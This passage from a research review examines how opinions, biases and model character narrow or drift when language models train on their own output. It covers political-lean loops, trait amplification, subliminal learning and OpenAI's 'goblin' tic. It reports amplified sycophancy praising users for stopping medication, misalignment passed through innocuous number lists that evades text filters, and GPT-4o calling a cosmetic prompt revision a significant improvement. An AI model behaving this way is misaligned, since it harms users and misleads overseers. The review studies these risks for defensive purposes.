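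These results came from separate runs, but both could occur in the same run because the measures respond to different kinds of overlap. Suppose 100 problems of 20 words each all begin "Find the smallest positive integer n such that" and have nothing else in common. BLEU between any two of them is about 0.35, too low for R-Zero to put them in the same cluster, so the penalty would be as low as possible. But only 64% of their two-word sequences would be distinct, compared with 100% if the openings had been different too.

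After 50 steps, the measure used by Yu and colleagues began to rise again, which they attribute to the problems becoming much longer rather than to new ideas. In the invented example, lengthening each problem to 60 words would raise the share of different sequences from 64% to 88% if the added words had nothing in common, even though every problem would still have the same opening. A developer watching this measure would have had an early warning, but could then have mistaken the later rise for a recovery.

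R-Zero's penalty was more misleading, perhaps because it was part of the reward. The Challenger could learn to write problems that kept the penalty low, but it had no direct incentive to improve the two-word measure. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports a related problem in another self-play experiment, where rewards rose steadily even though the complexity of the generated tasks was unstable.

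Human examples helped prevent the loss of variety. Yu and colleagues developed R-Few, which shows the Challenger up to five human-written examples at a time and also trains the Solver on human examples. The examples came from a random 1% or 5% of a dataset of 232,000 questions. The problems' length and the variety of their two-word sequences stayed stable. With the 5% sample, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 on mathematics and general reasoning tests, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero.

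### From problems to opinions

As with these exercises, the same opinion can be worded in many ways. A memory of earlier rounds would be useful for opinions too, because it could make it possible to detect an argument that returns in a later batch.

Two mathematics problems can count as the same if the same program solves them, but there is no obvious equivalent test for questions that a program can't solve, such as whether to ban cars. Li and colleagues acknowledge that R-Diverse may not work in areas that are hard to formalise. Huang and colleagues likewise say that R-Zero depends on objective standards of correctness, although *G-Zero* has since extended self-play to open-ended requests.

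Prism's clusters might not separate opinions well either. Embeddings often place opposing views on the same topic close together, so arguments for and against a car ban could land in one cluster. If the arguments against the ban disappeared, the cluster would still count as visited.

R-Quest's pairwise check would be easier to adapt, because it instructs a model in ordinary language. A developer could ask the model whether two answers take the same side for the same reason. None of these experiments tested that, and a model that recognises repeated exercises may be less reliable at comparing contested views.

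Mathematics also has outside tests with correct answers, and researchers looked for repetition because R-Zero's scores on those tests were falling. A model could stop producing any arguments against the car ban and still score just as well on them.

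## Do opinions and moral stances narrow over generations?

To see whether views are narrowing, someone has to label the positions in each generation's text. A few researchers have done this or something close to it, mostly with small models and American politics. Some measured how widely the views were spread, and others measured only the average position.

### GPT-2 and the news

For *Bias Amplification*, Wang created generation 0 by fine-tuning GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Wang then cut the original articles into 64-token blocks, had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and trained the next generation on the continuations. Wang repeated this process up to generation 10 and used a classifier to label each generated article as left, centre or right.

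Wang reports these shares but doesn't measure variety. The last column below gives the chance of disagreement implied by the shares, treating each label as a stance. The left and centre figures for generations 0 and 6 are approximate because Wang says only that the centre share stayed at about 35%.

| | Left | Centre | Right | Chance of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human articles | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |
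| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 5% | 48% | 47% | 0.55 |
| Generation 0 | 11% | 35% | 54% | 0.58 |
| Generation 6 | near 0% | 32% | 68% | 0.44 |

The average moved right and the spread shrank as left-leaning articles almost disappeared, even though the prompts were balanced in every round. The right-leaning share rose well above its level in the original GPT-2, so the model was not just returning to its starting point. Wang always chose the most likely next token, which may have turned a modest lean into a strong one. Ren and colleagues analysed a similar case, in which every generation settles on its most likely hypothesis.

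The labels are a rough guide to opinion. The classifier learned from the ratings of whole outlets, so it detects whether an article resembles those from right-leaning outlets, which could depend on vocabulary as much as on political position. In one example, the fine-tuned models consistently replaced "undocumented immigrant" with "illegal immigrants". By generation 10, much of the text was also incoherent repetition, which a classifier trained on human journalism may not label reliably.

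### Remedies that kept human text

Wang tried three remedies. The first was to train for 25 passes over the data instead of five, so that each model copied its data more closely. This slowed the drift at first but not later, and the writing got worse. Keeping a random tenth of the human articles in every round worked much better, with 41.9% of articles leaning right at generation 10. Keeping all earlier data gave 42.7%. Both figures are below the 53.7% at generation 0, so human text stopped the drift to the right in this experiment.

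Wang's conclusion that bias can keep growing when model collapse is under control rests mainly on a second experiment, which started from centrist articles only. With a tenth of the human articles kept in each round, the writing quality held up, but the share of centrist articles rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. The chance that two randomly chosen articles differed in political leaning fell by about half, to roughly 0.21, regardless of how the remaining articles were split between left and right.

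This is clear narrowing. Human text can restore only the disagreement it contains, though, and the human articles in that experiment presumably came from the same centrist set, so they would have pushed the model the same way.

Wang also ran a simulation in which large samples offered no protection. It gave each sample more weight if the previous model had assigned it a higher probability. If the weights equal the previous model's probabilities, and that model also wrote the samples, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. With two stances, a 60:40 split would become 69:31 after one round, 84:16 after two and 96:4 after three. Wang used a continuous scale, on which the distribution shifted and became more peaked.

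An analysis of GPT-2's neurons supports Wang's view that political drift and declining quality are separate problems. Across 66 trained versions of the model, the weights of 3,243 neurons correlated with political lean, those of 1,033 correlated with text quality, and 389 neurons were in both groups. Two groups of those sizes picked at random from the 9,216 neurons tested would share about 364. The evidence is only correlational, because Wang did not alter the neurons to see the effect.

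### Senators' tweets drift towards the middle

Kovač and colleagues measured the average and spread of political lean. They took tweets that US senators posted in 2021 and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model score each one from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right). They then built five human datasets, with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tweets from the left-wing half, and ran a separate training loop on each.

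The average lean changed in three ways:

- When the human tweets leaned strongly to either side, the lean weakened.
- When they leaned moderately left, it strengthened.
- When they leaned moderately right, it reversed.

These look like three different effects, but a single pull towards a point slightly left of centre could produce them all. Suppose each loop ends halfway between the average of its human tweets and a score of 42:

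| Average of human tweets | Average at the end | Effect on the lean |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31 | weaker |
| 46 | 44 | stronger |
| 54 | 48 | reversed |
| 80 | 61 | weaker |

The figures are invented, but the pattern matches the results, including the larger shifts for more extreme starting points. Kovač and colleagues suggest that there may be two tendencies, one towards neutral content and one towards the left. When they left out neutral tweets, the asymmetry became stronger. Loops that used only one of the four base models gave broadly similar results, though Falcon was somewhat further left and Llama was less far left.

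The spread of political leanings also narrowed. The share of neutral tweets rose, the shares of extreme left and extreme right tweets fell, and the moderate shares on both sides stayed about the same. The non-political share rose only slightly, so the tweets remained political.

It is less clear that positions disappeared. The scale runs from radical to neutral, so a tweet that makes the same demand in milder language can move towards 50. Some of the change may therefore be in tone, which is part of persona, rather than in stance. Separating the two would require labelling what each tweet supports or opposes.

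### How the human data change the drift

The same team also asked which kinds of human text make a loop lose variety and quality. They sorted posts from Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia into 800 clusters, ran loops of 20 generations on each, and used regression to relate the properties of the human text to the losses. This table gives the pooled results. A negative coefficient means that clusters with more of the property tended to have larger losses.

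| Property of the human text | Later quality | Later semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | −0.060 | −0.013 |
| Semantic diversity | +0.011 | no clear effect |
| Quality | +0.062 | +0.019 |
| Length | −0.133 | no clear effect |

Lexical and semantic diversity have opposite effects on quality, but the evidence that they have opposite effects on later semantic diversity is weaker. Higher lexical diversity was associated with larger losses of semantic diversity, while the pooled coefficient for semantic diversity was almost zero. That coefficient was positive in all eight single-dataset regressions, though at most four of those results can have been statistically significant. Differences between the datasets may have hidden a small protective effect in the pooled figures.

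The result for lexical diversity raises a concern about wording filters, which are meant to increase it. Kovač and colleagues suggest that it might protect a training loop to keep lexical diversity low unless semantic diversity rises with it. That advice goes beyond their evidence, because they compared collections of human text that already differed in many ways, whereas a filter changes which generated texts enter the pool. R-Zero's wording penalty and SeRL's ROUGE-L rule both improved mathematics scores, so the effect of raising lexical diversity may depend on the task.

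The share of generated text also mattered. In one collection of tweets, loops hardly changed when a sixteenth of the new data was generated. Losses grew as the share rose to an eighth and a quarter, then levelled off at half or more.

When the researchers mixed three kinds of text in one loop, later losses in each kind were linked mostly to human data of the same kind. Only three of the 21 significant links between human data and later losses crossed from one kind of text to another. This suggests that varied encyclopedia paragraphs would not keep opinions varied in social media posts, but that is an inference, because the researchers measured embeddings and quality scores rather than opinions.

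### Bias in biographies

The biography experiment by Proskurina and colleagues is a useful contrast because it included repeated training on human text. Their model read a biography and chose between two professions. For each of 28 professions, they subtracted its accuracy on women's biographies from its accuracy on men's, then combined the differences:

gap = √(average of the squared differences)

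The table shows the gap, in percentage points, after a first round of training on human text and after further rounds. In the seeded versions, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography. In the few-shot versions, it wrote a new biography after seeing three real ones.

| Further rounds | Human text only | Same model continues, seeded | Same model continues, few-shot | Restart each round, seeded | Restart each round, few-shot |
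|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

The gap stayed between about 11 and 13 with human text but rose in every version with generated text, though unevenly. In the seeded version where the same model continued, the advantage of female over male nurses grew from 9 points to 43, and that of male over female professors grew from 22 to 31. However, the model became less stereotyped about interior designers, with the gap shrinking from 30 points to 21.

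The gap grew before general knowledge scores fell much. After four further rounds, the score had dropped from 42.1 to 34.6 with human text and to 33.8 with seeded text, so generated text was not the main cause of the drop. Repeated training on biographies seems to have caused most of it.

The few-shot column shows that a gap can also shrink because the model gets worse, since a model that guessed every profession would have no gap. By the fifth round, the general knowledge score was 24.6, about what guessing would give on four-option questions, and accuracy on professions had also dropped.

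These results show bias, which is different from opinion. A model can fail to recognise male nurses without expressing a view on whether men should be nurses, and it could stop opposing a car ban without any change in the gap. The gap also does not measure spread, because it compares accuracy for two groups. The experiment is still relevant because the gap changed a lot while lexical diversity changed little for most professions, so a check on wording would have given little warning of the growing bias.

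### Values in a single round of training

The opinions a model picks up in one round depend heavily on who wrote the data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through training. At regular points they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o label the answers as support, neutral or oppose. The labels matched human judgement on 92 of 100 checked answers.

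SFT had the largest effect, often very early. When the smaller Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots, its neutral share on immigration rose by 38 points and reached its peak range in the first tenth of training. Bhatia and colleagues think the model picked this up from WildChat's replies, which were written by GPT-3.5, a model they say tends towards neutral and refusal-style answers.

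Training on Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and answers, instead raised support for immigration by 15 points and the neutral share by only 1. Alpaca came from the Self-Instruct pipeline, so its instructions had presumably passed a filter for overlapping wording. The researchers did not compare Alpaca with an unfiltered version, so the filter may not have contributed to the tilt towards support.

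Preference training usually changed the model's stances less, because the chosen and rejected answers in a standard dataset expressed nearly the same views. But on climate change, DPO raised the support share by 1 point, while SimPO, a related method, raised it by 27. When the researchers built pairs that differed clearly in values, preference training could reshape the model's stances. The views in the rejected answers may therefore matter as much in a self-training loop as those in the chosen ones.

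Bhatia and colleagues report the average share of each stance by topic, which does not show how much a model's answers to a single question vary. An even split on immigration could come from a model that gives mixed answers to every question, or from one that consistently supports half the proposals and opposes the rest.

### When users are part of the loop

Models also learn from people who have been talking to models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that this exchange could entrench beliefs until the alternatives disappear. In their mathematical model, users tell an AI what they believe, the AI combines their beliefs, and each user treats its answer as independent evidence. Users thus count their own opinions twice. The group becomes locked into a false belief when

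number of users × AI's trust in each user × users' trust in the AI > 1

where trust of 1 means giving another's belief full weight. With 100 users and trust of 0.2 in both directions, the product is 4 and the group goes wrong. With trust of 0.05 it is 0.25 and the group finds the truth. Large groups don't automatically cross the threshold, since people may give each other's views less weight as a group grows.

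The researchers then simulated the exchange with 100 agents, all run on the small model GPT-4.1 Nano. Each agent held a belief taken from a Reddit debate, for example about whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, the agents consulted an "authority", which ran on the same model and had access to all their beliefs. Another model placed each belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

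This simulation measured the spread of views, which shrank on all four topics. On the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the agents' views began in two clusters and had converged near 0.9 after 200 rounds. But the agents had instructions on how far to trust the authority, and a single model was used for every role, so some convergence was likely from the start. The simulation shows how repeated consultation can narrow beliefs, but it provides little evidence about self-training because no model was trained during it.

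Qiu and colleagues studied real conversations in WildChat, which has about 838,000 of them from 167,000 users over a year. They extracted concepts, arranged them in a tree, and measured how far apart the concepts in users' messages were. For concepts about morality, politics or religion, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

They also checked whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a new model version, and on their main measure it did at all three switches they could test. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not (p = 0.07). The researchers call this early-stage evidence because other changes at the same time could have affected what people wrote.

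The usage data show how varied the subjects of people's messages are. Two users who argue opposite sides of abortion may raise exactly the same concepts, so either concepts or stances could narrow while the other stays varied.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tracked the variety of stances in a self-training loop with and without a wording filter. The table shows how close each study comes to this.

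| Study | Repeated training on generated text? | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | yes | shares of left, centre and right, which allow spread to be calculated |
| Kovač and colleagues | yes | average lean and the shares at each level of lean |
| Proskurina and colleagues | yes | bias between men and women |
| Bhatia and colleagues | no, a single pass | average stance on each topic |
| Qiu and colleagues, simulation | no, prompting only | spread of beliefs |
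| Qiu and colleagues, usage data | outside the researchers' control | spread of concepts in users' messages |

The first two rows are the best substitutes, and they show that political variety can shrink in loops of small models without any filter. Mitchell's experiment with the text-entropy filter showed that filtering can keep the wording within documents varied. Together, these results make hidden narrowing plausible, but they don't show whether a filter would slow it or speed it up.

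The evidence is also limited by model size. The models in the two political loops had fewer than 2 billion parameters. Roe and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion, but they tracked the strength of traits.

Researchers could conveniently run the missing test on the senators' tweets. One set of loops would reject generated tweets that overlap too much with the pool and generate replacements until it reached the usual number. A second set would skip the check. Kovač and colleagues already score 250 texts per generation, which is enough to compare the main bands of opinion. The sample would need to be larger for rare views, because a position found in 1% of tweets would be missing from about 8% of such samples by chance.

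## Does a model's character spread or fade, and can filtering stop it?

A model that trains on its own text might turn into an exaggerated version of itself, such as a cheerful model becoming giddy or a flattering one becoming servile. In the broadest test so far, Roe and colleagues found this to be uncommon, except under one kind of training. They first trained models to show one of seven traits, then trained them round after round on their own output. The traits were mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy (flattering agreement), misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA's stock, and misalignment, which they instilled with examples of reckless financial advice.

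The researchers compared SFT on chat answers, SFT on free-form documents like those on the web, and DPO. GPT-4o-mini then scored each model's answers to 12 prompts per trait for trait strength and coherence, each out of 100.

### Copies of copies

In the SFT runs, each round usually restarted from the original model, so a trait could pass from one round to the next only through the training text. Most traits held steady or faded. When a model trained on 250 or 1,000 of its own answers per round, bliss stayed about level, and in some runs it lasted 20 rounds without growing.

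Traits did sometimes grow when the datasets were very small, but a tiny change could reverse the result. One model that learned superstitious optimism from 24 examples became more superstitious when it then trained on 30 or 40 of its own answers per round. With 26 starting examples, the trait had almost vanished by the sixth round.

Training on documents amplified a trait in only 12 of 270 runs. Five of these involved bliss, five NVIDIA pessimism and two misalignment. In the clearest cases, the trait grew with 30 documents per round but held steady or faded with 50.

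Roe and colleagues also repeated some SFT settings with new random seeds. When they kept the model that had first learned the trait, 43 of 170 repeats amplified the trait, though the rate ranged from 20 of 30 for one set of hopelessness runs to none of 20 for superstitious optimism. When they retrained that first model too, only 1 of 170 repeats amplified the trait.

The second figure may make amplification look more fragile than it is. The researchers had searched for the fewest examples that would instil each trait to a given strength. For hopelessness, going from 14 examples to 16 moved a model from barely showing the trait to showing it strongly. With a new random seed, the retrained model often never picked up the trait, so later rounds had nothing to amplify. A developer can therefore learn little from this result about a trait that a model already has.

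Most models whose traits grew under SFT also broke down. One superstitious model ended up writing mainly lucky emojis, and a hopeless one kept repeating "I'm sorry". The worrying exception was sycophancy, where the amplified models stayed fairly fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

### Why repeated preference training is different

DPO reliably amplified traits when each round continued from the previous round's model. The published DPO runs used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, while the SFT tests went up to 70 billion parameters. Bliss and superstitious optimism grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. Superstitious optimism grew in every run with at least 80 pairs of answers per round.

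Restarting from the original model each round mostly removed the effect. Roe and colleagues tried to bring it back with more aggressive training, and the scores rose only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset. Even then, the scores stopped rising after the second round.

But carrying the weights forward isn't enough to amplify a trait. When the researchers trained one model continuously on its own documents, no trait grew. DPO probably amplifies traits because its rejected answers push the model away from weaker versions of them. Traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model one round older than the one that wrote the chosen answers, rather than from the original model.

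The judge's coherence scores stayed fairly high in most DPO runs, so a developer who checked only fluency could have missed the change. In one representative run, the average sentence became much shorter by the fourth round, which would have been easier to notice.

Output variety at first rose with the trait, so a good score for varied wording would not rule out that the trait was being amplified. Variety was measured by the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next words at each point in a text. It later fell sharply in three runs, all of which had also lost coherence.

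The study doesn't show whether the range of personas shrank, because it tracked the average strength of one trait at a time. The experiments were also small compared with commercial training, and they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model's weights instead of the weights themselves.

### The goblin habit

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a clearer case of a habit spreading, in which OpenAI's commercial models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

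The cause became easier to find after GPT-5.4, when the habit grew again. At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, with instructions to be playful and avoid taking itself too seriously. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style during reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that score highly. Staff compared outputs for the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

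Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but the habit didn't stay there. As creature mentions rose under those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI proposes that reused outputs then made the habit stronger:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word.
3. The model uses the word more often in later training.
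4. Developers reuse some of those outputs as SFT data.
5. The next round of training makes the word more likely still.

Some evidence supports the last two steps. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", and the model used those words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. But its training had begun before anyone found the cause, so the reward itself may also have contributed. OpenAI gives no figures that separate the effect of the reward from that of the SFT data.

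### What a word filter leaves behind

A filter for new wording would probably have missed the goblins. Two 20-word answers that share only the phrase "little goblin" have a ROUGE-L score of 0.1, far below the usual limit of 0.7. The phrase could therefore appear in every answer in a pool without making any two of them similar enough to be filtered out.

OpenAI instead filtered out training data that contained the creature words. This kind of filter can stop a model from learning a known habit from reused text, but it depends on a good list of words. The investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A filter that removed every mention of pigeons would also delete an ordinary answer about keeping them.

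The filter doesn't directly affect the style behind the words. For example, a model might explain a software fault with "A little goblin is hiding in your cache." If the filter removes that sentence, the model can still learn from "A sleepy wizard has misplaced your cache," which has no listed creature but makes the same kind of joke in the same voice. If training kept rewarding this kind of joke, a new verbal tic could replace the old one.

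For this reason, removing the reward was probably the more important fix. OpenAI did that too, and it retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. Because GPT-5.5 was already in training, OpenAI also had to add an instruction against talking about creatures when it used the model in Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI did not report how much each change helped or whether the playful style remained after the creature words were gone.

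### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The goblins could be found by a word search, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can pass from one model to another through text that never mentions it. They called this effect subliminal learning.

In the best-known version, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They keep only outputs made up entirely of numbers and separators. A "student" that starts from the same model, without the owl instruction, is then trained on these lists and afterwards names the owl as its favourite animal much more often. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) cites an increase of 48 percentage points. Cloud and colleagues also passed on misalignment this way, even after removing numbers with negative associations.

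Their theory relies on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in output on the training prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by Jd. If a copy of the original takes one small step towards those outputs, with squared error as the loss and a step size of η, its weights move by

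η JᵀJd

The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

d · (η JᵀJd) = η ‖Jd‖²

This can't be negative. Unless the teacher's outputs on those prompts are identical to the original's, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the prompts are about. One such step doesn't guarantee that the trait will appear. The argument also doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights, because the same change could have a different effect on it.

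Self-training often meets this condition, because the developer trains a copy of the model that wrote the data or an earlier version of it. Filters that check the text may therefore be least effective where hidden transfer is easiest.

Gisler and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model discarded paraphrases that strayed from the original meaning, and a keyword filter removed any that hinted at the animal. Training another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the remaining paraphrases still raised its preference for the chosen animal, by 19.1 points for dolphins and 11.1 for eagles, compared with a copy trained on paraphrases from a model with no such instruction. The effects for elephants and wolves were small, and the effect for owls could have been chance.

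The preference passed to the student even through sentences that contradicted it. A teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased insults about them, such as a claim that they are vicious bullies, and the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A check with another judge found that the teacher had softened or reversed the insult in fewer than 0.5% of the accepted paraphrases, so such changes are unlikely to explain the result. But no human systematically checked the paraphrases, and a preference for dolphins may behave differently from a political or moral view.

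If the same thing happened with opinions, a model trained on a balanced set of arguments might still become biased. A filter could keep equal numbers of texts for and against a car ban, while some pattern in their wording passed on the preference of the model that wrote them. This is speculative, but it gives developers a reason to test the model that writes the data as well as the data. They could ask it direct questions or use persona vectors, which detect traits in a network's activations.

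### How general is the effect?

Subliminal learning depends on how models are trained and tested. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the LoRA add-on. In their tests, transfer was strongest at intermediate sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt, the instruction placed before a conversation. A Qwen model was trained on number lists from a wolf-loving teacher, under a system prompt that called the student "ChatGPT". When tested with the same prompt, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. The figure was 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's usual one, compared with 8.9% before this training. A developer who tested under only one prompt could therefore miss almost all of the effect.

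The title is an overstatement, though. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo reported transfer in a 160-million-parameter model when they trained all its weights. They also found that teacher and student need not share starting weights, training data, size or design, though the effect was much weaker when they didn't, as this selection of their number-list results shows. A student counts as a success if its preference exceeds that of every comparison model.

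| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median gain among successes, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The last column leaves out the students that failed, so it overstates the typical effect in the lower rows. Sensitive tests like this one can also detect transfer that others miss. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and a Qwen model of the same size. With a Qwen teacher, the OLMo student chose cats in 1.7% of its answers, compared with 1.5% before training. The evidence suggests that a shared base model is not necessary but makes transfer far more likely to matter.

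Tang and colleagues also looked for the signal in the numbers. They counted how often the biased teacher began its lists with each number, then replaced the numbers in ordinary lists with random draws at those frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. Three versions of Pythia still showed 40–92% of the original transfer, while four OLMo models showed 5–36%. In some models, a slight preference for certain tokens can therefore transfer much of a trait. A filter that compares pairs of texts would not detect this preference, because no two lists have to look alike.

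*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports hidden transfer in eight more training tasks, although its strength varied. In a summarising task, a preference for whales passed on almost completely, while one for giraffes did not pass on at all. The paper also presents a method that identified and prevented the transfer without harming performance, so hidden traits can be removed in at least some cases.

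Traits can also spread through a judge model's scores, which even a perfect text filter would miss. In Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model picked up a trait from the scores that a biased judge gave it. When the researchers removed the difference between the biased judge's scores and an ordinary judge's, the transfer stopped. They also detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model from the student's, which is a practical reason to avoid using a closely related model to select training data.

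A hidden trait can pass from teacher to student and still fade over repeated rounds. The number-list and paraphrase experiments tested only one such step, so they don't show that hidden traits must grow. If each copy kept 90% of a trait's strength, only 35% would remain after ten rounds. Most of the traits that Roe and colleagues seeded did not grow under SFT, even though they were openly visible in the training text.

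### A style that survives rewriting

If wording carries a model's style, a developer might try to remove that style by having another model rewrite the data. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a model's style survives such rewriting. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite answers from five chatbots in several ways, then repeated their test of identifying which chatbot wrote each answer. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

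| Version of the answer | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.8% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that a model's signature lies in meaning as well as wording. The clues that survive paraphrasing probably include which points a chatbot raises, how much detail it gives and how it organises an answer, all of which a paraphrase is supposed to preserve. Summarising removes much more of the signature, but also much of the content that made the data useful.

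Their overlap scores show that a consistent style could easily pass a wording filter. Two answers by the same chatbot to the same prompt had an average ROUGE-L score of 0.41, so the 0.7 rule would usually admit both. Answers by different chatbots scored 0.26. In a large pool, each new answer would have more chances of a close match, but the filter would still reject only near-copies, and answers can share a recognisable style without being that similar in wording.

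Training passes these styles on. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's answers to the same prompts. A classifier could tell the two resulting models apart 98.9% of the time, so each had picked up the style of its source.

When two models learned from the same source, their styles converged. The researchers trained Llama and Gemma base models on conversations written by ChatGPT, and a classifier's accuracy in telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. This is direct evidence that differences between the models narrowed, but it does not show whether either model's own answers became less varied. It also concerns recognisable style in general rather than personality.

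### Holding character in place during training

Choosing a different training objective may work better than cleaning the text. In their Dark Triad experiment, Vennemeyer and colleagues found no significant change in personality under ORPO or KL-regularised training, even after 800,000 tokens. ORPO combines ordinary SFT with a term that favours a chosen answer over a rejected one. KL-regularised training adds a penalty when the model's predictions move away from those of a fixed reference copy.

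Personality scores still drifted under DPO, even though it used the same kind of preference pairs as ORPO, with unsafe answers among the rejected ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues hypothesize that the SFT part of ORPO limits this drift because it trains the model to keep giving the chosen answers a high probability, whereas DPO rewards only the gap in probability between the chosen and rejected answers. Their experiments used LoRA training on mid-sized models.

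The protection could come with weaker mathematics performance. After 800,000 tokens, the Llama model trained with ORPO solved 60.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, while one trained with inoculation prompting solved 73.5%. Inoculation prompting explicitly requests bad behaviour in some training examples so that the model won't show it without such a request. It made the model harder to trick into harmful answers, but the model's personality drifted about as much as with SFT.

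Scores for gender bias, truthfulness and toxic language stayed broadly stable during training, even where Dark Triad scores rose. A developer who ran only those standard checks would have seen little sign of the drift.

These results come from a single round of training, and the protection could weaken over repeated rounds if the reference model changes. In Roe and colleagues' DPO loop, each round used the latest model as both its starting point and its reference. If a trait rose by 5 points per round despite the reference, ten rounds could add 50. Keeping the original model as the reference throughout might prevent this build-up, but neither study tested this over repeated rounds.

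### New instructions, same weights

Models can also revise themselves without training. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, test the new versions and decide when to stop. The models' weights stayed the same across all 54 runs, so the study can't show what repeated training would do to a model's character.

It does give a clear example of new wording with little visible effect. GPT-4o rarely stopped revising on its own, and one run produced 101 versions. About 30% of the distinct words in a typical version were new, while the length settled at 200 to 300 words. In one revision, GPT-4o changed labels such as "Enhanced" to "Unbounded", kept the same eight sections, and described the result as a significant improvement. A filter that rejected only prompts with more than 80% overlap would probably have accepted most of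 these versions.

Stroganov then checked 20 of GPT-4o's revisions. For each, the model answered a question once under the old prompt and once under the new one. GPT-4o itself then judged which answer was better, comparing the pair in both orders. Its choice changed with the order in all 20 cases, so it had no reliable preference. Because this test compared quality, the answers could still have differed in tone or stance.

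Other models changed their identities as well as their vocabulary. Gemini 3 Pro did so repeatedly, moving in one run from "Strategic Thought Partner" to "Agile Strategist" and then "Insight Engine". Grok 4 once renamed itself "Lumen" when told to make itself happier. Yet honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred among the values that all six models wrote into their prompts, and these values stayed stable even over 100 revisions. Stroganov measured values from the text of the prompts, so a model's answers could have changed while "honesty" stayed on its list, or stayed the same after it took a new name.

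## What should stay varied, and how can it be kept?

Less variety is a fault only where someone wanted variety. A developer would be glad if ten thousand answers from a model all refused to help build a bioweapon, but should worry if all ten thousand supported a car ban. People disagree about which questions should get varied answers, and until someone decides, an auditor can't tell whether a loss of variety is damage or success.

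### The case for a steady character

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to hold. A business that builds on Claude can give it a new name and personality, but can't instruct it to abandon its core identity or principles. This is partly because Claude talks with so many people that a seemingly harmless lie in one conversation could damage trust in all the others. A model whose honesty varied from one sample to the next would be unreliable, even if that variation matched the variation among people.

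Anthropic doesn't ask for uniform opinions. It wants balanced perspectives where relevant, and it worries that a model nudging huge numbers of people towards its own views could cause a "homogenization of views". It also treats deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. If a self-training loop drifted towards "undecided" answers because the judge model favoured cautious prose, Anthropic could hardly count that as safe neutrality.

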